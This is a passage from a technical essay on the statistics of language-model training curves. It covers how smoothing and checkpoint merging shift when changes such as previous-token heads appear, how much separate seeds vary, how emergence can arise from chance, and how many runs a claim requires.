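| Exponential average | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Mean of five saves centred on this one | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trailing mean passes the halfway point two saves late and the exponential average three saves late. In PolyPythias, previous-token heads typically form between steps 1,000 and 2,000. If the jump is first visible at step 2,000, it would appear at step 4,000 in the trailing mean and at step 5,000 in the exponential average, which is six billion tokens too late. If a researcher smooths only one of two metrics that rose together, the smoothed one will appear to rise later.

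The centred mean crosses the halfway point at the right time but spreads the jump over several saves. It reaches 0.2 at save −2 (step 512 in this example), when the original metric is still zero, so a low threshold would date the head's onset too early. A centred window also needs later checkpoints, so it can't be used at the end of a run or to monitor training live.

The exponential average reduces independent noise as much as a trailing mean of nine checkpoints, and it gets halfway to a new level sooner than the trailing mean, which gets there four saves late. But it takes longer to get 90% of the way, reaching that point at save +10, compared with save +8 for the trailing mean.

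When a metric climbs steadily, the best window depends on how steep the climb is. If it rises by $\beta$ per checkpoint, a trailing mean of $w$ checkpoints is too low by $\beta(w-1)/2$. With independent noise, its typical error as an estimate of the run's current trend is

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\beta(w-1)}{2}\right)^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{w}}.$$

With checkpoint noise of 0.03, this gives:

| Window | Slow climb, $\beta$ = 0.001 | Faster climb, $\beta$ = 0.01 |
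|---|---|---|
| 1 checkpoint | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 3 checkpoints | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 5 checkpoints | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 9 checkpoints | 0.011 | 0.041 |

On the faster climb, averaging three checkpoints works best, and averaging nine is worse than not averaging. A centred mean avoids this bias as long as the climb is linear. No single window works well for a whole run, because most metrics rise quickly at some point and then level off.

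### Five checkpoints are not always the same stretch of training

The problem is worse early in training, when many suites save on a roughly logarithmic grid. In PolyPythias, a trailing window of five covers these steps:

| Window ends at step | Steps of the five checkpoints | Distance covered | Last step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 | 480 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000 | 1,872 | 15.6 |
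| 5,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4,000 | 5 |
| 143,000 | 139,000 to 143,000 | 4,000 | 1.03 |

The last column shows that, relative to how fast the model is learning, averaging over a fixed number of checkpoints smooths the early part of the curve much more than the later part.

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, studied a family of models whose developers used a similar grid, saving checkpoints after every step at first, then every 10 steps, every 100 and finally every 1,000. The study's longest window has 20 checkpoints, so one ending at step 1,000 would reach back to step 9, when the model had barely begun to train. The uneven spacing did not affect the study's main figures, which use only the last 20% of checkpoints, where the spacing is even.

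A researcher can instead define the window by a ratio of steps, such as everything within 10% of the current step. In a PolyPythias run, this window contains 21 checkpoints around step 100,000 but only one around step 2,000. Averaging over more checkpoints around step 2,000 would mix models from quite different stages of training, so a researcher can reduce the error there only by using more test inputs, denser checkpoints or more runs.

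### Mean or median?

You can also take the median of each window instead of the mean. In the accuracy series used earlier to illustrate outliers, the five checkpoints centred on the outlier scored 0.52, 0.50, 0.31, 0.53 and 0.52. Their mean is 0.476, but their median is 0.52. The outlier also lowers the mean of every window that contains it, so one bad checkpoint becomes a shallow dip five checkpoints wide.

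A centred median also handles a clean jump better. In the example that jumps from 0 to 1, the centred median of five saves is 0 up to save −1 and 1 from save 0 onwards, the same as the original curve. A trailing median is still two saves late, but it doesn't spread the jump over several saves.

Despite these advantages, the median is noisier than the mean. For independent normal errors, the median of five values has a variance of about $0.29\,\sigma_e^2$, compared with $0.20\,\sigma_e^2$ for their mean, so it is about as precise as a mean of three or four checkpoints.

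The median can also hide real events completely. If a head stops working for two checkpoints and then recovers, a five-checkpoint median doesn't show the dip, while a five-checkpoint mean still shows 40% of it. A median is therefore sensible when the main worry is damaged files, but poor for finding brief losses of function. Plotting the original values behind the smoothed curve lets readers see what the smoothing removed.

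### Averaging the parameters

Many recent papers on "checkpoint averaging" do something else. They average the parameters, number by number, to make a new model, and then measure the metric on that model. In general,

$$f\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\theta_i\right)\neq\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w}f(\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of checkpoint $i$ and $f$ is the metric. For attention, the reason is easy to see. Before a head converts its scores into weights, it calculates each score by multiplying a query by a key. Suppose the two are single numbers, 1 and 3 at one checkpoint and 3 and 1 at the next. Both checkpoints give a score of 3. If averaging the parameters changes the query and key to 2 and 2, the merged model gives a score of 4, which neither checkpoint ever had.

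Nishida and colleagues argue that late in training, a merged model should score about the mean of its checkpoints' scores, because the metric is roughly linear in the parameters between checkpoints that lie close together. But in their tests of a 13-billion-parameter model, merging also raised scores. With one of the windows, the average over all tasks rose from 0.477 to 0.483, and its standard deviation fell from 0.006 to 0.004. A linear approximation cannot explain the rise, so the curvature it leaves out must matter.

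The third method they tried was majority voting among the checkpoints' answers. They treat its expected score as the average of the checkpoints' scores, but the two aren't generally equal. If three checkpoints are each right on 70% of questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 78%. Voting, like merging, can therefore score higher than every checkpoint in the window.

Merging checkpoints can help much more while the learning rate is still high. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (ByteDance, 2025), merging raised one model's score on the HumanEval programming test from 31.1 to 36.6, and a larger model's from 54.3 to 61.6. Both models had trained at a constant learning rate, and the merged versions performed about as well as models whose learning rate was lowered at the end of training.

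A curve of merged models at such a stage is therefore closer to a forecast of how each checkpoint could perform after the learning rate falls than to a record of how it performs now. The forecast can help someone decide whether to continue an expensive run. The curve is harder to interpret in a study of how an ability develops, because it shows the abilities of merged models, which never existed during training.

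It is less clear whether merging avoids the delay of a window average. Wang and colleagues argue that it does, because old scores lower an average of scores, while a merged model shows the run's current ability. In their example, the merged model scored higher than the mean of its five checkpoints, and sometimes higher than the best of them. But the merged model still contains the old parameters, and a gain from lower noise can hide a loss from lag.

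Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, measured the two effects together. They mixed the final checkpoint $\theta_T$ with the average $\bar\theta$ of the most recent checkpoints,

$$\hat\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_T+\alpha\,\bar\theta,$$

so that $\alpha = 0$ is the last checkpoint and $\alpha = 1$ the full average. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the end of training, it should follow a parabola in $\alpha$. Removing noise pulls the loss down, and moving back towards older parameters can push it up.

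Over five small runs with different data orders, the full average was worse than the final checkpoint by 0.00073 bits per byte. The best mixture tested, $\alpha = 0.4$, was better than the final checkpoint by 0.00079. A parabola through these results predicts an improvement of 0.00072 at $\alpha = 0.55$, and the measured improvement was 0.00071. So a merged model can lag behind the run even at the end of training, though these differences are tiny and come from one kind of small model.

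Evaluating the last checkpoint instead of a partly averaged model can reverse a comparison between training methods. When Ousherovitch and Wang kept the final learning rate at 15% of its peak instead of 5%, the last checkpoint got worse by 0.0038 bits per byte, but the partly averaged model got better.

Lag is a bigger problem early in training. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* found that after 204 billion tokens, merging checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart gave worse results than not merging. Giving newer checkpoints more weight helped at that stage, but later the weighting made little difference. *Extra-Merge* (2026) found that equal weights gave the lowest and most stable loss. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) limits the lag by averaging only the last few checkpoints.

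The evidence that merging checkpoints makes training curves easier to read comes mainly from Wang and colleagues. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the order of the scores matches the order of the checkpoints. It is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if the score goes up and down at random. Merging four checkpoints raised $\tau$ on 13 of 14 benchmarks and lowered it on MMLU, from 0.25 to 0.20. Merging twelve gave a lower $\tau$ than merging eight on ten of the 14 benchmarks.

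That last comparison is weak. Eight of the 14 values for twelve checkpoints are multiples of 1/18, as they would be if each curve had only nine points and no ties. With nine points and no trend, $\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.27. Kendall's $\tau$ also doesn't measure delay, so a curve that rises smoothly but far too late can still score 1.

Wang and colleagues also say that merging reduces the variance between runs. Their evidence is a comparison of models trained on mathematics, code and general knowledge, whose curves cross less often after merging. This makes the three corpora easier to tell apart, but it does not show that two seeds of one configuration become more alike.

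Developers increasingly release merged models. The published A.X K2 base model is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, which span about eight billion tokens (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). The base model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) is also a merge. When a merged model is plotted after a run's ordinary checkpoints, any jump from the last one may come from the merging rather than further training.

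*Nemotron 3 Super* also gives the longest record of merging during a run, over 25 trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, merged models scored 2 to 4 points higher on average over 12 benchmarks. The gap mostly closed as the learning rate fell during the last five trillion tokens. Some of the gain may be due to selection, because the developers tried three windows at each point and plotted the best. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merged models to see whether merging reduces checkpoint noise at the end of training. The equal average of all 13 checkpoints in the final window ranked best overall, though some of its lead could also be luck because there were so many candidates.

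These results are about loss and benchmark scores, and they may not hold for attention heads. In the 160M Pythia model that Tigges and colleagues followed, some functions moved from one head to another. If a window contains checkpoints from before and after such a move, the merged model combines each head's parameters from its working and non-working states. Either head might then work well, poorly or not at all, even if one of the two worked perfectly at every checkpoint. Taking the highest head score at each checkpoint and averaging those scores avoids this problem, because it doesn't merge any parameters.

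## What can the curve of a single run show about training in general?

Window averages and merged checkpoints sharpen the picture of one run, but they add nothing about how another run would have gone. How much that matters depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher measures one 14M model and finds that a previous-token head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The same plot could illustrate three claims:

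- In this run, the head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000.
- Runs of this configuration usually form such a head between those steps.
- Language models form such heads after two to four billion tokens.

The run's own checkpoints can establish the first claim. The second covers every run the configuration could produce, and the measured run is only one of them. The third also covers other model sizes, architectures and corpora, so no number of extra seeds for the 14M model could establish it.

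### A sample of one

Trott treats this as a problem of samples and populations. Researchers can study only a few of the possible language models, and their conclusions apply to the rest only if those few are representative. He defines a *model instance* by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Choosing a population means deciding which of these may vary. The nine new 14M runs share an architecture and a corpus, so they are a sample from a narrow population. Someone who finds a mechanism in GPT-2 and attributes it to language models in general is generalizing from one model to a population in which all three vary. Trott argues that the field has no agreed account of which differences between models matter, so researchers cannot say what population a given model represents.

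A general claim also has to say what the models are supposed to have in common. Trott lists five possibilities:

- **Function:** some component in each model does the same job.
- **Development:** the components form at similar points in training.
- **Position:** they are at a similar depth.
- **Relations:** they work with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
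- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions of parameter space.

In his own measurements, previous-token heads developed in much the same way across seeds, but their positions varied more, so a run can be typical in one respect and not in another.

Trott considers the objection that interpretability may be *idiographic*, meaning that it describes individual cases, rather than *nomothetic*, meaning that it looks for general laws. Other seeds don't matter to someone who only wants to know how one deployed model works. Trott accepts this, but replies that much of the field does look for universal mechanisms, and that the work would be far more tractable if findings carried over from one model to the next. The objection is weaker for studies of training than for studies of finished models, because few people have a practical interest in how one particular 14M Pythia run learned to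 use the previous token, and researchers study such a run as a guide to others.

Another objection is that automated tools may soon analyse every new model from scratch, which would make generalising unnecessary. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models alike to make sense of all the results. For training curves, automation also makes only the analysis cheaper and does not reduce the cost of a second training run.

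The most practical objection is that most models don't have repeated seeds or intermediate checkpoints. Trott thinks the situation is even worse, because the released models reflect particular research and commercial interests and so aren't a representative sample. But he points out that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate. He recommends the suites that do exist, and notes that a study of where heads form doesn't need intermediate checkpoints. His reasoning seems right, though it offers little to someone who has one 7B run and no budget for another. That person can limit the claim to that run, or rely on evidence from smaller models about how much runs vary.

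### When one run serves well

There is a reasonable case for not repeating runs. Any one of the nine 14M runs would have been enough to date the rise in previous-token attention in the other eight, to the nearest checkpoint. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude from their fifty runs that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Repetition is also expensive. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so ten runs of a 160M model cost about as much as one run of a 1.6-billion-parameter model on the same data. If seeds barely affect the metric, the larger model may well be the better use of the money.

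A single run can also show that something is possible. In the 160M Pythia model described earlier, a head copied names for about 12,000 steps and then stopped. This refutes the claim that heads always keep their functions, regardless of the results from other seeds.

A smooth curve with little checkpoint noise does not show how far the run deviates from the mean curve. The researcher with one 14M run would have been right about when the head forms, but reporting its layer would have been wrong for roughly half of the other runs, and the curve would not have shown which finding held more generally. The argument for relying on a single run therefore depends on evidence from repeated runs of similar models on similar metrics. Relying on one run is fairly safe for previous-token attention in another small Pythia-style model, but much less so for a metric that nobody has measured on more than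 one seed.

It fails badly when runs don't scatter around a common value at all, but split into separate groups.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of models per configuration to see what such splits look like. They studied *emergence*, the sudden appearance of an ability with increasing model size. Some researchers think a model needs a certain size to learn the ability, while others think the jump is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues propose that success at a given size is partly luck, and that the odds change gradually as models get larger.

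In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers in reverse order, with markers for the position of each digit, because earlier work had found that this helps with longer numbers. The researchers varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer and, separately, the depth from 1 to 12 layers. They trained models from 200 random seeds at each size and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

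None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers in any run. Once the models had two heads per layer, or three layers, the outcomes split into a low cluster and a high cluster. Above that size, the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy grew gradually with size, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common outcome jumped from failure to success at a particular size, and a researcher with one run per size will usually see something close to the most common outcome.

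Some invented numbers show how gradual odds turn into a jump. Let every successful run score 90% and every failed run 0%.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 72% | 90% |

Training one model per size gives four independent draws. There is a 54% chance that the curve stays at zero up to some size and at 90% from then on, which looks like a clear case of emergence. The jump can come at any of the three steps between sizes. There is a 39% chance that the curve falls at least once as the models get larger. Otherwise it is flat. None of these curves resembles the steady rise in the odds of reaching 90%.

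The published examples fit this picture. Zhao and colleagues show that one seed number gives a sudden jump across model sizes and another gives a nearly straight line. But they note that the same seed number produces unrelated initial parameters in models of different sizes, so the two curves don't show a consistent difference between two seeds. They are also the two most extreme examples out of 250.

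The extreme examples come from a second task, in which models learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to extend this to 60. As the models got wider, their average accuracy first fell and then rose. Among runs above 50% accuracy, however, the average kept improving with width. The overall average dipped because runs were less likely to succeed, which a single run per width could not have shown.

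All-or-nothing scoring could have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure,

$$\mathrm{error}(f,X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{i} L\big(f(x_{0\ldots i-1}),\,x_i\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss of model $f$ on token $x_i$ given the correct tokens before it, and $X$ is the set of test examples. For each example the measure takes the loss on the worst token, then averages over examples. It has no threshold, and the runs still fell into clusters.

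### The same pattern in language tasks

Pretraining a large model 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues ran their test with real language models by starting from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a published model with half a billion parameters. They reset the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. With 10%, one group still failed and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all the models scored about 25% or higher.

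The distribution of loss on the answers also had two peaks at 10%, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of ordinary training loss had one smooth peak. Two runs with nearly the same training loss can therefore differ completely on a particular ability.

Larger models were more consistent here. With 10% MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version always scored around chance or better. However, it was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller model for two, so size may not be the only reason. The number of larger models is unclear, since the main text gives 80 per mixture and the appendix gives 20.

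In the third experiment, the larger models were less consistent. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds per configuration. The training examples fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that has learned the second rule scores 100% on such sentences, and one that has learned the first scores 0%. With a training mixture that mostly favoured the correct rule, models with three layers clustered around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. A researcher who used the spread between seeds in the smaller model to estimate the spread in the larger one would have badly underestimated it.

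These experiments don't show how often ordinary pretraining metrics have two peaks, because they concern generalisation to unusual test cases and the Qwen models share almost everything except their last layers. They also compare model sizes and data mixtures at the end of training, not checkpoints within a run. But a similar mismatch can arise over time, since the share of runs that have formed a head can grow smoothly with the number of steps while each run forms its head abruptly.

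### An average that no run followed

Averaging over runs can therefore create the opposite mistake. In these five invented runs, a head's score jumps from 0.10 to 0.80 between two checkpoints, but at a different step in each run:

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
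| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The mean climbs steadily for 5,000 steps. The length of that climb reflects how much the onsets differ between runs, not how fast a head forms, so a reader who saw only the mean curve would wrongly conclude that the head develops gradually. Adding runs tends to lengthen the climb, because a larger sample is likely to include earlier and later onsets.

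The median has the right shape and jumps at step 4,000, but it doesn't show that the onsets are up to 4,000 steps apart. If runs D and E never formed the head, the median would be the same up to step 4,000 and would stay at 0.80 afterwards. The mean would level off at 0.52, as if every run had a half-formed head.

To recover the typical shape, a researcher can shift each curve so that its onset is at zero, average the shifted curves, and report the onsets separately. This introduces its own bias, because a noisy curve is most likely to cross the onset threshold at a checkpoint where the noise happens to be positive. The averaged curve then shows a small jump at zero even if every run is climbing slowly. Using one set of test inputs to find the onset and another to draw the curve removes the bias from estimation error, but not the bias from checkpoint noise.

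### Some gains hold across seeds and others do not

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) contains both kinds of result. The study compares ordinary models with models trained first on artificial symbol sequences, for twelve combinations of corpus and model size. The values below are differences between the two methods, averaged over six checkpoints in the second half of training. They come from the study's only comparison with three seeds, at 3 billion parameters. The intervals follow from the three published differences if such differences are normally distributed across seeds.

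| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, points | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.7 | +2.1 to +4.4 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word), points | +3.1 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +2.4 to +3.7 |
| BLiMP, points | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −1.3 to +1.8 |
| BLiMP, quantifiers only, points | −8.7 | +3.9 | −0.3 | −17.6 to +14.2 |
| Loss on texts that repeat a word list (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 | −0.14 to +0.08 |

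For HellaSwag and LAMBADA, any one of the three seeds would have led to the right conclusion. The overall BLiMP result changes sign between seeds, and the result for quantifiers (words such as "every" and "few") could have supported almost any conclusion about how the method affects the model's grammar.

Checkpoint noise was already a reason to doubt the BLiMP results. In six of the twelve combinations, the effect on BLiMP at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the average over the six checkpoints. This never happened for average benchmark performance. If a result changes sign between neighbouring checkpoints of one run, there is little reason to expect it to hold with a new seed. But a result that is steady within a run may still be specific to that run.

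The study attributes the benchmark gains to better retrieval of earlier text, which the word lists in the last row measure. With the second seed, retrieval got slightly worse, yet the average benchmark gain was as large as with the first. The change of +0.014 is smaller than its standard deviation between checkpoints, so retrieval may not have changed at all. Retrieval did improve in all twelve combinations of corpus and size, which would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening if improvement and decline were equally likely, so this looks like a real tendency of the method. But the second seed casts doubt on whether better retrieval, at least as measured by this test, is necessary for the gains.

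### A late rise in one expensive run

Larger models are often trained with only one seed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that makes its predictions largely through concepts, some with human labels and others learned without labels. The *concept independence loss* measures how much these two groups overlap, and lower is better. In the model's only pretraining run, which used 1.2 trillion tokens and about 161,000 GPU hours, this loss stayed low for most of training, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of around 2.7.

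Madsen and colleagues blame the training schedules. The program hid a growing share of the input tokens, up to a planned 80%, and the model had to fill them in. The program also gradually supplied fewer of the correct concept labels and relied more on the model's own guesses. Both changes made the task difficult in the final third of training. The smaller trial runs had shown no such effect.

The metric certainly rose in this run, and the explanation is plausible. But the explanation rests on timing, and everything that changes with training progress reaches its most extreme value near the end, so the effects of the two schedules are hard to separate from each other or from the effect of training length. The rise could also be an accident of this run. A second seed with the same schedules would show whether the rise recurs, but not which schedule caused it. A better way to find the cause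 would be to restart from a checkpoint before the rise and continue once as planned, once with masking held constant, and once with the supply of concept labels held constant. Running each branch to the end would take about 54,000 GPU hours, but shorter branches might be enough.

The same metric shows how hard it is to judge one large run against predictions from small ones. Madsen and colleagues fitted a curve to smaller models and used the final model's total compute to predict a value of 2.16. The measured value was 1.55, after another 150 billion tokens with a revised recipe, and they describe this as better than predicted. A second fit, which uses model size and token count separately, predicted 0.62, so the model did much worse than that fit predicted. Without other runs at this size, nobody can tell whether either gap is larger than the usual difference between seeds.

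### How many runs are enough?

For a claim about what one run did, one run is enough, and more test inputs or checkpoints are the way to improve the evidence. For claims about a configuration, the answer depends on whether the claim concerns rare failures, the average run or the next run:

| Runs | Chance of missing a problem that affects 20% of runs | Highest failure rate still plausible after no failures | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for a new run |
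|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | – | – |
| 3 | 51% | 63% | ± 2.48 *s* | ± 4.97 *s* |
| 5 | 33% | 45% | ± 1.24 *s* | ± 3.04 *s* |
| 10 | 11% | 26% | ± 0.72 *s* | ± 2.37 *s* |
| 20 | 1% | 14% | ± 0.47 *s* | ± 2.14 *s* |

The second column is $0.8^n$ for $n$ runs. The third is the failure rate at which $n$ runs without a failure would have a probability of only 5%, or $1-0.05^{1/n}$. The last two columns assume that the runs follow a normal distribution with an estimated standard deviation $s$, and are

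$$\bar y \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar y \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n},$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean of the runs and $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

With more runs, the interval for the mean keeps shrinking, but the interval for a new run never gets narrower than about two standard deviations either way. Papers often plot the interval for the mean when readers want the one for a new run. Suppose five runs have an average onset of step 3,000 with a standard deviation of 400 steps. The average onset for the configuration is probably between about 2,500 and 3,500, but the onset of a sixth run would probably fall anywhere from about 1,800 to 4,200.

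Estimating a failure rate takes far more runs than estimating an average. Two of the ten 410M PolyPythias runs were outliers, which is compatible with a true failure rate from 3% to 56%. A researcher needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if 20% of runs fail, and 59 runs if 5% fail.

Normal intervals can fail completely when outcomes fall into two groups. If 80% of runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, all five runs in a sample will score 100% about a third of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that the next run is certain to score 100%. The 45% in the table is safer to use because it does not assume a normal distribution.

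For claims about language models in general, the variation between configurations matters as well. With $K$ configurations and $S$ seeds for each, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{KS},$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation between configurations and $\sigma_b$ the one between seeds. Take a budget of ten runs, with $\sigma_c = 0.08$ and $\sigma_b = 0.04$:

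| Design | Standard deviation of the overall mean |
|---|---|
| 1 configuration, 10 seeds | 0.081 |
| 5 configurations, 2 seeds each | 0.038 |
| 10 configurations, 1 seed each | 0.028 |

For a broad claim, ten different models with one run each are much better than ten seeds of one model. For the same reason, the twelve single comparisons of pre-pretraining are better evidence about retrieval in general than its three seeds. The design with two seeds per configuration is slightly less precise, but it lets researchers estimate how much of the variation comes from the seed. The formula assumes that the configurations are a random sample of the models the claim is about. They almost never are, as Trott's reply about released models implies, so the true uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount.

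### Plotting and comparing runs

A plot of ten or fewer runs usually has room for every curve as a thin line behind the mean or median. Readers can then see late onsets, failed runs and separate groups, which a shaded band of one standard deviation would not distinguish. A small table of each run's onset and final value lets others calculate whatever interval they need.

For a claim about a configuration, the unit of replication is the run. Suppose a researcher trains one model with each of two methods and measures a head's score on 1,000 sentences. Each model's score might have a standard error of 0.005 from the sampling of sentences, while scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04. A standard test that treats the sentences as the sample would then find a significant difference for about 81% of pairs of runs, even if the two methods were identical. The models in those pairs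 would really differ, but because of their seeds. More checkpoints from the same runs don't solve this. The pre-pretraining study calls a gain "stable" if its mean over six checkpoints exceeds its standard deviation across them. One of its 1-billion-parameter models has a stable gain of 4.1 points on BLiMP by this standard, but that gain comes from a single pair of runs.

A simple remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its onset or its average score over a window, and to compare those numbers. If the comparison is between two methods, it helps to give both methods the same seeds and to analyse the differences. For $n$ pairs, the variance of the mean difference is

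$$\frac{2\sigma_b^2(1-\rho)}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two runs that share a seed. In the pre-pretraining study, the three ordinary runs scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3 on BLiMP, and their partners scored 79.4, 80.3 and 82.2. The seed that did best with one method also did best with the other. Treating the six runs as unrelated gives a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points around the mean difference, while pairing them narrows it to ±1.5.

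Pairing does not always help this much. Summers and Dinneen found that tiny disturbances early in training can produce nearly the full spread between runs, so two runs with the same seed may end up no more alike than two with different seeds. The correlation is then close to zero, and pairing widens the interval by about 20% with five pairs because it leaves fewer degrees of freedom. If the two methods use models of different sizes, the same seed number doesn't give matching initial parameters, but the researcher can still train both models on the same batches in the same order.
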